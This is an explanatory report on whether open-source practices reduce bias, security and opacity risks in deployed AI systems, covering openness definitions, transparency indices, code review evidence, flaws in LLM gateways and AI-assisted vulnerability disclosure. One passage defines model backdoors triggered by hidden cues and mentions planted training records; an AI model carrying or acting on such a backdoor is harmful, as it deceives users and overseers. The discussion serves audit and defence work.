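# Open-source practices as a way to reduce risk in deployed AI systems

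## What can be opened in an AI system, and how openness is meant to reduce risk

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and share. Its developers usually also publish proposed changes before accepting them, keep a public list of known bugs, and release versions that others can copy and rebuild. *Open Source AI Discovery* notes that electric grids, medical software and smartphone apps all depend on such code.

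AI developers have adopted the term "open source" and some of its practices. The safety argument is that outsiders who can inspect an AI system may find faults that its maker missed or ignored, and that making a fault public gives the maker a reason to fix it. How well this works depends on which parts of the system are open and what people do with them after publication.

### How an open-source project works

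A project keeps its code in a repository, a shared store of every past version, often hosted on a site such as GitHub. A licence gives everyone legal permission to use, modify and redistribute the code. Without one, people can read the code, but copyright stops them from reusing it.

Anyone who notices a fault can describe it in the issue tracker, a usually public list of reported problems and what became of them. Anyone who can fix the fault can submit a pull request, a proposed change that reviewers can compare line by line with the existing code. A maintainer, someone with authority over what enters the project, then accepts the change, asks for a better one or rejects it. Maintainers periodically bundle accepted changes into a numbered release, and users have to install that release to get the fix.

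The European Open Source AI Index's *main-database*, a catalogue of AI models that a group at Radboud University in the Netherlands keeps on GitHub, is a small working example of open-source practices. At one count it had 40 issues, from nine people, and nine pull requests, of which the maintainers had accepted seven. Pull requests took three days to close on average and issues took about two months, which is unsurprising because someone still has to do the work that an issue describes.

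### The parts of a deployed AI system

In conventional software, a reader can in principle trace any output back to a line of code. But an AI model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and nobody can read weights as they read code. *Open Source AI* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024) summarises a 2023 meeting in Geneva where open-source leaders accepted that source code alone does not explain why an AI system produces a given output, and that the developers often cannot explain it either.

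The model is also only one part of a deployed system, the service that people use. Eight parts matter for openness, and opening each one lets an outsider check something different.

- Application code is the ordinary software that takes in requests, calls the model and acts on the answer. A reader can search it for conventional security faults and see where it sends users' data.
- Weights let an outsider run the model privately, put any number of test questions to it, alter it and probe its internal workings.
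- Training data is the material the model learned from. An auditor can count how often different groups or languages appear in it, look for planted or private records, and check whether test questions leaked into training.
- Training code includes the scripts that filter the data. It reveals what the developer threw out and what the training rewarded and, given the data and enough computing power, it allows a rebuild.
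- Settings are values that the operator picks, such as the risk score above which a system flags a person for investigation. Identical weights can treat people quite differently under another threshold.
- The system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before every user's request. It is in plain language, so anyone can read it and see, for instance, which topics the operator told the model to avoid.
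- Filters are separate checks that block some inputs or outputs. With access to them, an outsider can measure what slips through and whose harmless requests they stop.
- Logs record what the system did with real users. No other part offers that evidence, but logs also contain personal data, which is a good reason to show them to auditors and not to everyone.

A developer can open any combination of these components. Testing published weights without the operator's prompt and filters does not test the actual service, and the application code without the weights leaves out most of what determines the output.

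### What counts as open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that approves open-source licences, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. People need the system's components to exercise these freedoms, so the definition also requires developers to provide the parameters (the weights and similar values), the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

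Data information is the contested requirement. The developer must describe all the training data, including any it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list the public data and the data available from third parties, and explain how to obtain both. It does not have to hand over data it has no right to share. The Open Source Initiative words the demand more strongly on its explanatory page, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, where it asks for "all legally shareable data".

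Defenders of the compromise argue that a dataset is not source code. All Things Open, an open-source publisher, says that code gives a computer explicit instructions, whereas data influences a model only through patterns. The staff of the European Open Source AI Index disagree and want full access to training data sources. Two of them, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), observe that no such model would do anything without its terabytes of text and images.

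For the narrower purpose of finding faults, the critics have the better case. An auditor can learn from a good description that a hospital's records went into a model, but needs the records themselves to count the women among the patients or find a few hundred planted documents. The hospital may still be right to withhold its records, and a definition that excluded every model trained on medical records would have drawbacks of its own.

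The argument continues. In November 2026, the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reported on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future. Stasenko, who founded the AI company Pleias, goes further than either side in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* (2026), and holds that open-source AI does not yet exist in the sense that open-source software does.

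A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate versions saved during training. An open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, but usually comes without the training data or the full training code. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service.

Each type has a prominent current example. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on a widely watched capability ranking in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the open-weight Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the leading closed models task by task and rates it level or ahead on several. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a model (Apertus) on public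 supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

| Type | What outsiders receive | What they can examine | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Use of the service, plus whatever documents the developer publishes | Inputs and outputs | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| Open-weight | Downloadable weights | Outputs in any quantity, and the model's internals | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
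| Fully open | Weights, training data, training code, intermediate versions | All of that, and where a behaviour came from | Apertus 70B (Swiss AI Initiative) |

Companies have an incentive to blur these distinctions because "open source" is good advertising. Critics call this openwashing. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) uses the term for marketing restrictively licensed models as "open source", while others use it for marketing any partly closed model as open. Liesenfeld (2025) accused the French company Mistral, which released the weights of Mistral Large 3 but not the training data, of openwashing. The practice is so widespread that the label now carries little information. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that supplied the data recipe the Open Source Initiative asks for.

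*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, gives some reason to think this dispute is only about a word. Users there judge openness by what they can do with a model, and for most of their purposes the weights are enough. The study therefore argues that critics should apply the charge more precisely.

The open-source label matters when a company offers it as a reason for trust. Proton, a European provider of private email, told users that the code of its assistant Lumo was fully open source, so anyone could verify that it was private and secure. But Proton left readers to guess which models Lumo used, as Dingemanse (2025) pointed out, so they could not check those models.

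### Three risks, and the steps from publication to repair

An AI system is biased when it treats some groups of people worse than others without good reason, through either its decisions or its errors. Wladawsky-Berger gives the example of a lending system that learns from historical loans and repeats past discrimination.

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a fault that an attacker could exploit. It may be in the application code, or in the model itself as a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. People who work on AI safety also use "flaw" more broadly for any condition that lets a system behave in an unsafe, insecure or otherwise unwanted way.

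An AI system is opaque when outsiders cannot find out what it does or why. Publication removes the opacity that comes from secrecy. The rest comes from the weights, which are hard to interpret even when anyone can download them. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld call weights the most inscrutable component of a model, and weights are also the component that companies release most readily.

The traditional argument that openness reduces such risks is Linus's Law, named after Linux creator Linus Torvalds, which holds that with enough eyes on the code, every bug is shallow. The law combines five successive steps, each of which can fail.

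Openness reduces risk only if someone examines what has been opened. The Chinese model YuLan-Mini is about as open as models get, with published data, weights, code and documentation, yet in May 2025 the European Open Source AI Index (2025) found that every version of it had fewer than 150 downloads a month. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were open-weight. If the most used models get the most scrutiny, then most scrutiny goes to models whose training data outsiders cannot see.

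Someone inspecting an open system has to recognise a fault when they see it. In code, a competent reader may spot a missing password check. A model's weights have no such line to read, so the inspector has to think of a test that provokes the bad behaviour and then run it. An attacker needs to go no further than this step, because finding a fault is enough to exploit it.

Whoever finds a flaw then has to report it, which requires a channel that somebody reads and some assurance that the company will not sue. Someone then has to repair the flaw. A code fault may need one changed line, but a bias learned from the data may need new data and more training, and the retrained model has to be tested again.

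Finally, the repair has to reach the running system. A company that hosts its own model can replace it for all users at once, but people who downloaded the weights keep the faulty copy until they choose to replace it. The published version may also differ from the one in service. For example, it is unclear whether the code X published for its social media feed matches the code it runs.

Because every step depends on the one before, the chances multiply. If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, all five succeed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If one step succeeds only 10% of the time, the total drops to about 4%, and it could not rise above 10% even if the other four never failed. These rates are invented, but the arithmetic shows why publishing more material does little for a project whose maintainers never answer reports.

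### How open leading developers are

The broadest measure of company disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Several relate directly to the five steps: whether a company releases its training code, discloses its system prompt, keeps a change log, pays for reported faults, explains how to report them, and states its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers.

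The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year. The average fell partly because the team rewrote the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, but some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

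Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The scores are also becoming outdated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models they cover, such as Claude 4, o3 and Llama 4, and newer models have since replaced these.

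Releasing a model's weights doesn't reliably indicate how open its developer is about everything else. Wan and colleagues found that developers of open-weight flagship models scored higher on average than closed developers, but scores within the open-weight group were sharply divided. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models have far more influence, averaged 30.

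The European Open Source AI Index rates models instead of companies. Its staff and volunteers mark 14 features of each model as open, partial or closed and link to the evidence. The index's 2024 forerunner gave those marks 1, 0.5 and 0 points. *How Open Are Open Models?* reported 12 open features and one partial for the leader, OLMo 7B Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI, which comes to 12.5 points out of 14. The current public list ranks models without giving totals. On 27 August 2026, YuLan-Mini ranked first, followed by Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo 3, with xAI's Grok 2 and Proton's Lumo at the bottom.

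Other scales rank the same few projects highest. In December 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) scored OLMo 89 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 67 on its openness index. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rated the documentation of 39 models against questions drawn from the EU's AI Act. Apertus 70B scored highest, with 38 out of 42 points, and the mean was 26.9.

None of these scales counts faults found or repaired, and they do not all measure the same kind of openness. IBM leads Wan and colleagues' Transparency Index by a wide margin, but its Granite model is in the lower half of the European index's roughly 120 entries, a few places below DeepSeek R1, whose maker scored 32 on the Transparency Index. A company's Transparency Index score is based on its answers to questions about its conduct, while the European ranking is based on its release of data, weights and code. The European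 index is therefore more useful to an auditor who wants to search a model's training data, and the Transparency Index to someone who has already found a fault and wants to know whether the company has a way to receive the report.

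## Public code review and the search for security flaws

Application code is the easiest part of an AI system to inspect, because people can read it line by line. In open-source projects, outsiders can review each change before the project accepts it and search the finished code for flaws afterwards.

### One change, from pull request to merge

In an invented but ordinary case, a company's apps reach their AI models through a gateway, an open-source program that passes each request to the right model. A volunteer writes 200 lines of code that let administrators change the gateway's settings without restarting it.

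The volunteer opens a pull request with a short explanation, and automated checks start within minutes. They build the program to see whether it still runs, then run the project's tests, which run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A static analyser searches the code for dangerous patterns, such as inserting a user's text into a database command. Another tool looks for passwords the author left in by accident. Some projects also use fuzzing, which gives a program malformed inputs until something crashes.

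A reviewer then reads the diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes. People are better than the tools at judging whether the feature is a good idea and whether the code does what its author thinks it does. The volunteer answers the reviewer's comments and revises the code, and the checks run again. Once a maintainer is satisfied, they merge the change into the main code.

Suppose the volunteer forgot to make the program check that the person changing the settings is an administrator. Every automated check may still pass. The tests confirm that an administrator can change a setting, but nobody wrote one to confirm that an ordinary user can't. The static analyser searches for dangerous lines, so it may not detect that a line is missing. The reviewer has the best chance of catching the mistake, but a diff shows only what the author wrote, so the reviewer has to think of the missing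 check unprompted.

Code can also pass automated tests and still fall short of reviewers' standards. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR showed maintainers AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, and the maintainers would have turned many of them down.

Careful reading takes time, and projects sometimes skip it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked pull requests that AI agents had written on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged ones had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written code. But 40.1% of the agents' pull requests were reviewed only by the developer who had assigned the agent the work. The comparable figure for human-written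 pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author.

Review also depends on the good faith of the people who run it, which an attacker abused in the xz backdoor of 2024.

### The many-eyes claim

The programmer Eric Raymond coined Linus's Law, the claim that enough eyes make every bug shallow. A fuller version, which the US law firm Nixon Peabody quotes, holds that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly identify almost every problem and the fix will be "obvious to someone". Raymond was therefore claiming that bugs would be fixed quickly as well as found quickly.

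The discovery half has a simple mathematical form. Suppose each reviewer has probability p of noticing a particular bug, independently of the others. One reviewer misses it with probability 1 − p, and all n reviewers miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of finding a bug, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 10% with ten reviewers, 63% with a hundred and 95% with three hundred. A large group of poor reviewers is therefore likely to find the bug, provided these assumptions hold.

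The chance that public review finds a security flaw depends on how many people read the faulty code, which may be far fewer than the number who use the program. A project can have a million users and a file that nobody has opened in ten years. Public review has no chance of finding a bug in that file while it goes unread.

Reviewers also tend to share blind spots, because they learned from the same books and use the same tools. Suppose each reviewer still has an average 1% chance of noticing a bug, but one bug in ten is a familiar kind that each reviewer has a 10% chance of spotting, and nobody recognises the other nine. A hundred reviewers will find nearly all the familiar bugs and none of the rest. Their chance of finding a randomly chosen bug drops from 0.63 to 0.10, and another thousand reviewers with the same training would barely raise it.

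The formula also gives a reason to prefer specialists. Three reviewers who each have a 30% chance of noticing the bug have a 0.66 probability of finding it between them, slightly higher than the hundred reviewers who each have a 1% chance.

The many-eyes claim is especially weak for vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs annoy users, and some users report them. But *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, by Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, points out that users don't generally come across vulnerabilities while browsing the web. Someone has to look for them by thinking like an attacker, which most developers aren't in the habit of doing.

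Alexopoulos and colleagues traced who had reported 4,756 vulnerabilities in four large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the Apache web server, the PHP programming language and Mozilla's programs, including Firefox. They counted 2,193 reporters, both people and organisations. About 80% of the reports came from 20% of the reporters, so a project without these frequent reporters would lose most of its reports. The most productive reporters specialised in particular projects and kinds of flaw. First-time reporters still supplied a significant part of each year's total in all four projects.

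### What happened in real projects

The most direct test of Linus's Law in code review comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Meneely and co-authors analysed 159,254 code reviews, 185,948 saved changes and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. They measured how many developers had reviewed each file and how experienced those developers were, then tested whether these measures were statistically associated with the vulnerabilities that review had missed.

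Files with more reviewers were more likely to contain a vulnerability, even after adjusting for file size. Files were less likely to contain one if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

Earlier work had found much the same for the people who write code. Linux kernel files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as other files, according to a study that Alexopoulos and colleagues summarise. In *Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law*, Meneely and Williams (2010) repeated the analysis on PHP and on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, and added 18 months of new Linux vulnerabilities. The association held in all three, and they raised the possibility that a project can have too many developers.

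The data do not fully support that reading. Difficult, security-critical files attract more developers, more reviewers and more people looking for flaws. A study of this kind can count only the vulnerabilities that somebody found, so a neglected file with five undiscovered holes counts as having none. These results show that the number of reviewers is a poor guide to safety, but not that adding a reviewer makes a file less safe. The result on experience is more useful, and it fits the arithmetic, in which raising p can help more than raising n.

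In *Linus's Law*, Favato, Ishitani and colleagues (2019) tested whether smaller projects with more developers have fewer flaws, and found no sign that they do. In seven popular Java projects, files with more contributors had more flaws. In nearly a hundred Python projects, the number of flaws was unrelated to the number of forks (personal copies of a project), which the team used as a stand-in for the number of developers. This is weak evidence either way, because the team counted flaws with static analysers, which flag suspicious patterns rather than confirmed bugs, and many people who fork a project never read its code.

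According to Nixon Peabody's summary, GitHub reported in December 2020 that vulnerabilities in open-source programs went undetected for about four years on average. If the law held for vulnerabilities, people would find them quickly. The true average may be even longer, because this one leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

The best-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source library that encrypted traffic for a large share of websites. A feature called the heartbeat lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short text and asking for it back. The sender also states how long the text is, but OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a single word, claim that it was about 64,000 characters long, and receive the word followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include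 passwords or the server's private encryption key.

As with the missing administrator check, something was left out. An outside contributor omitted the comparison, and the core developer who reviewed the code did not notice. OpenSSL released the code in March 2012. The flaw became public in April 2014, after a researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon had independently found it. Anyone could have read the faulty lines during those two years, but very few people did. OpenSSL had roughly one full-time worker and received about $2,000 a year in donations, while some of the richest companies in the world relied on its code without paying for it.

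### Flaws in the software that runs AI

AI infrastructure has the same kinds of flaws. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway much like the invented one, connects a company's applications to models from more than a hundred providers. It stores the company's access keys for each provider and handles every prompt and answer, so anyone who controls the gateway can use those keys and read that traffic. According to the security company Wiz, LiteLLM is present in about a third of cloud environments.

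*Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) describes two serious flaws in LiteLLM that researchers at Check Point, another security company, published in October 2026. One was a missing permission check, which let anyone with an account change the running gateway's configuration and potentially take it over. The other let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and expose the keys. An engineer at the security company Black Duck called the flaws "familiar application security failures". Check Point reported them to LiteLLM privately, and versions 1.83.9 and later contain the fixes.

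Wiz had published its own findings a month earlier in *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), which describes how researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to search LiteLLM's code for places where user input runs as code. They found several problems, including a login check that accepted invalid credentials on one route into the gateway. LiteLLM patched that flaw, but Wiz saw attackers exploiting it on decoy servers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack.

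Wiz also examined 3,074 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet and found that 9.6% either accepted the default master key or required no login. Reviewers can make the defaults safer, but they can't change settings on servers that other people run.

LiteLLM's code still had serious flaws after both companies searched it. On 6 December 2026, OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026) listed another flaw, rated critical, that let people read files without logging in. LiteLLM had to fix it in each of the four release lines it was maintaining at the time.

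Public searches have also found many flaws in vLLM, a widely used open-source program that runs models on servers. The security company Trail of Bits lists more than two dozen of them. In many, a user sends a small image or video along with a setting that tells the server how to enlarge or divide it, and the server applies the setting before checking whether the result will fit in memory. One request can tie up a machine that serves many people. The fix is again to add a missing check, in this case a sensible limit enforced first.

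All of these are faults in ordinary software. People could find them without knowing what the models had learned, and fixing them did not address bias in the models' answers.

### What AI reviewers changed

AI reviewers raise both numbers in the many-eyes formula. They are cheap enough to run on every file, including files no person has opened for years, and the best are good at recognising vulnerabilities. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. *Project Glasswing* (Kearns, 2026) reports that five million automated tests had missed the FFmpeg flaw.

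Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because attackers could have used the same skill. Instead, it started Project Glasswing in April 2026 and gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that outsiders can measure only this open-source part, since companies can patch their own products without telling anyone.

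Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source code and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By then, six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real (90.6%) and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%). If the unchecked findings were confirmed at the same rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

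Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws, and it knew of patches for 75 (14%). Some maintainers had asked for raw findings, and Anthropic had sent out 1,129 of these unchecked, including 175 that the model rated high or critical, so the 530 are not simply a subset of the 1,094. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Finders usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and much of that time remained. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. Maintainers were also overloaded, with serious flaws taking two weeks to patch on average, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

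In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a prominent security writer, welcomed the discoveries but complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He also found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust.

Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could exploit them. It also keeps a public ledger that reduces the need to trust the company. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Changing even one letter of the description would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the description hasn't changed, though this doesn't prove that the flaw was real or important.

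Schneier's complaint about the shortage of patches has held up better than Anthropic's first explanation of it. The May figures in the table below cover flaws of every severity. They come from the update and from dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) current dashboard.

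| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number of unpatched reports tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic sent roughly 149 reports a week and learned of about 23 patches a week.

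The 90-day window had closed by 20 August for everything Anthropic had reported by 22 May, so it can no longer explain much of the shortfall in patches. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those 1,596 early reports, which is very unlikely, about 60% of the early reports would still have had no known patch in November. Some of these must be false alarms or flaws that were fixed quietly, but the rest are probably flaws that nobody has repaired.

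VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, draws a harsher conclusion in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which compares 37,966 findings with only 217 that the ledger marks as fixed. The comparison is unfair to both Anthropic and the maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Cornelißen checked the criticism against the dashboard and likewise found it partly right and partly based on a misreading. But Anthropic's own numbers are confusing. The dashboard counts 629 patches, while the ledger marks 217. Garrity (2026) had already noticed a similar mismatch in September, 421 against 202, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

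VulnCheck makes a stronger case about the quality of the findings. In September, among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers have reasons to play down faults in their own work, but they also know which parts of the code an attacker can reach.

The dashboard's headline accuracy of 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that the security firms accepted as real. The accepted findings include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so a "true positive" can still be of no use to the project that receives it.

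In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck examined 34 reports on curl, a very widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. These results don't refute the 94.2% figure, which describes findings that paid experts had reviewed, but they suggest that those experts had been saving maintainers a lot of work.

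Many of the discoveries are still serious. The dashboard lists a critical flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites. The dashboard also lists a critical flaw in OpenSSL, which people had been watching closely since the Heartbleed bug twelve years earlier.

### Why repair became the bottleneck

Anyone with enough computing power can search a thousand projects for flaws at once by running a thousand copies of a model. Repairs are harder to scale up, because most of them have to go through the few people who know the code and have permission to change it.

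When a report arrives, a maintainer has to reproduce the problem and decide whether an attacker could exploit it. Somebody then writes a patch, and the maintainer has to check that it fixes the flaw without breaking programs that rely on the old behaviour. The project then publishes a new release, often an advisory for users, and sometimes a separate fix for each older version it still supports. Many maintainers do this in their spare time. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) puts the normal load for a popular project at two or three bug reports a week, and some projects now get hundreds at once.

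Projects with paid staff have coped much better. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla, which employs Firefox's core developers, had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also said that companies using its Claude Security product had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in three weeks. In the same update, it said it knew of 97 patches from open-source projects. The speed of repair depends on whether someone has the time and authority to make the fix, not on whether the code is open, since Firefox is open source too.

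AI can find flaws and also write patches, which should help. But METR found that maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass the tests, so someone still has to read each patch carefully. A project that receives a hundred reports, each with a mediocre patch, may be no better off.

Some newer programmes therefore do more of the work before they contact a maintainer. GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). In Patch the Planet, a programme from OpenAI and Trail of Bits, security engineers check what the models find and also send patches with the reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which introduced the programme in June, states that "discovery alone does not protect users". Trail of Bits'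 *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 37 merged patches at the launch, after work on an initial 19 projects.

Trail of Bits has since raised that count to 466, out of 2,036 potential bugs it has reported across 70 codebases. That is 23%, nearly twice the 12% on Anthropic's dashboard. Another 213 patches were waiting for maintainers to accept them. The comparison is rough because projects apply to join Patch the Planet, so their maintainers are presumably more prepared than most to deal with reports. Still, it is the best available evidence that sending patches gets more flaws fixed than sending reports alone.

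A merged patch can still fail to reach users. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi describes "backport gaps", where a project has fixed a flaw in its main code but not in a version that people have installed. These gaps are dangerous because the public fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Even when a fixed version exists, every operator still has to install it. Anthropic's count of 629 patches does not measure installation, so the number of flaws removed from running systems must be lower.

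### Money for maintainers

Because of Heartbleed, large companies started paying for some of this work. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative with money from technology companies. The initiative paid for two full-time developers to work on OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet depended on.

Its main successors are the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and Alpha-Omega, a related project that pays for security work on important open-source software. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Google DeepMind, GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI put a total of $12.5 million into the two organisations (OpenSSF, 2026). Several of these companies build the models that now produce many of the reports.

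In the Linux Foundation's announcement, a security director at Amazon credits Alpha-Omega with helping the foundation behind the Rust programming language adopt a safer way of publishing packages. The director also credits it with making critical fixes possible in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and PyPI, the main library of Python packages. Amazon helps fund Alpha-Omega, so this account isn't independent, and these examples don't show how many more reports maintainers could deal with because of its funding.

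The sums are small next to the backlog. Divided equally among the 680 projects that had received Glasswing reports by November, $12.5 million comes to about $18,000 each, enough for perhaps a month or two of one security engineer's time. In August 2026 Anthropic committed a further $35 million in credits to open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The credits can pay for an AI model to sort reports and draft patches, but not for maintainers' living expenses.

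Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, supported the March funding but warned that grants alone would not solve the problem that AI tools were causing for security teams. ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security* (2026) quotes him as saying that overworked maintainers need help sorting and processing security reports, and that OpenSSF has people who can provide it. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), written after serious flaws were discovered in PHP that autumn, asks policymakers for sustained investment. A one-off grant can clear a backlog, but maintainers will still be needed to fix the flaws that the next model finds.

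## Auditing published training data and model weights

Suppose a company trains a model to rank job applicants by adjusting its weights until its rankings match the company's past hiring decisions. The training code would be the same whether the company had hired fairly or had turned women away for twenty years, so a reviewer could check every line and learn nothing about the bias. To find it, someone has to examine the data or test the finished model.

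Outsiders can audit a model's training data or weights only if the developer gives them access. They can examine the data to see what the model could have learned, and run tests on the weights to see what it actually does.

### The LAION audits

The best-known audits of training data concern LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets for AI research. OpenAI had kept private the training data for CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, and in 2021 LAION released LAION-400M as an open substitute. LAION collected image addresses and captions from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, and used CLIP to discard poor matches. It published the result as a table of about 414 million rows, without the images themselves. Each row held an image's address, caption and a few other details, including a flag for content that was not safe for work. LAION also set up a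 page where anyone could search the images.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, started with that page. They typed ordinary words such as "Asian", "aunty" and "Latina" and got pornography back, some of it showing rape. But the page used CLIP to choose its results, so the fault might have been in the search rather than the data. They then downloaded the whole table and found every caption containing "desi" (a word for South Asian people and things), "nun" or "Latina". Among these rows, they counted those whose caption or address also contained one of seven words, such as "porn" or "sex". The share was 34.1% for "desi", 16.4% for "nun" and 28.2% for "Latina". LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the images in the dataset were unsafe.

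Those percentages are probably too high. One of the seven words was "hot", and a plain text search also matches the "hot" in "photo", which is common in image addresses. The team didn't report a count for a neutral word, which would have shown how many harmless rows the search matched. LAION's own flag doesn't give a better estimate. It marked only 164 of the 11,782 suspect "desi" rows as unsafe, so either the flag missed many unsafe images or the word search matched many harmless ones. The results from the search page are harder to dispute, because anyone could run the same searches.

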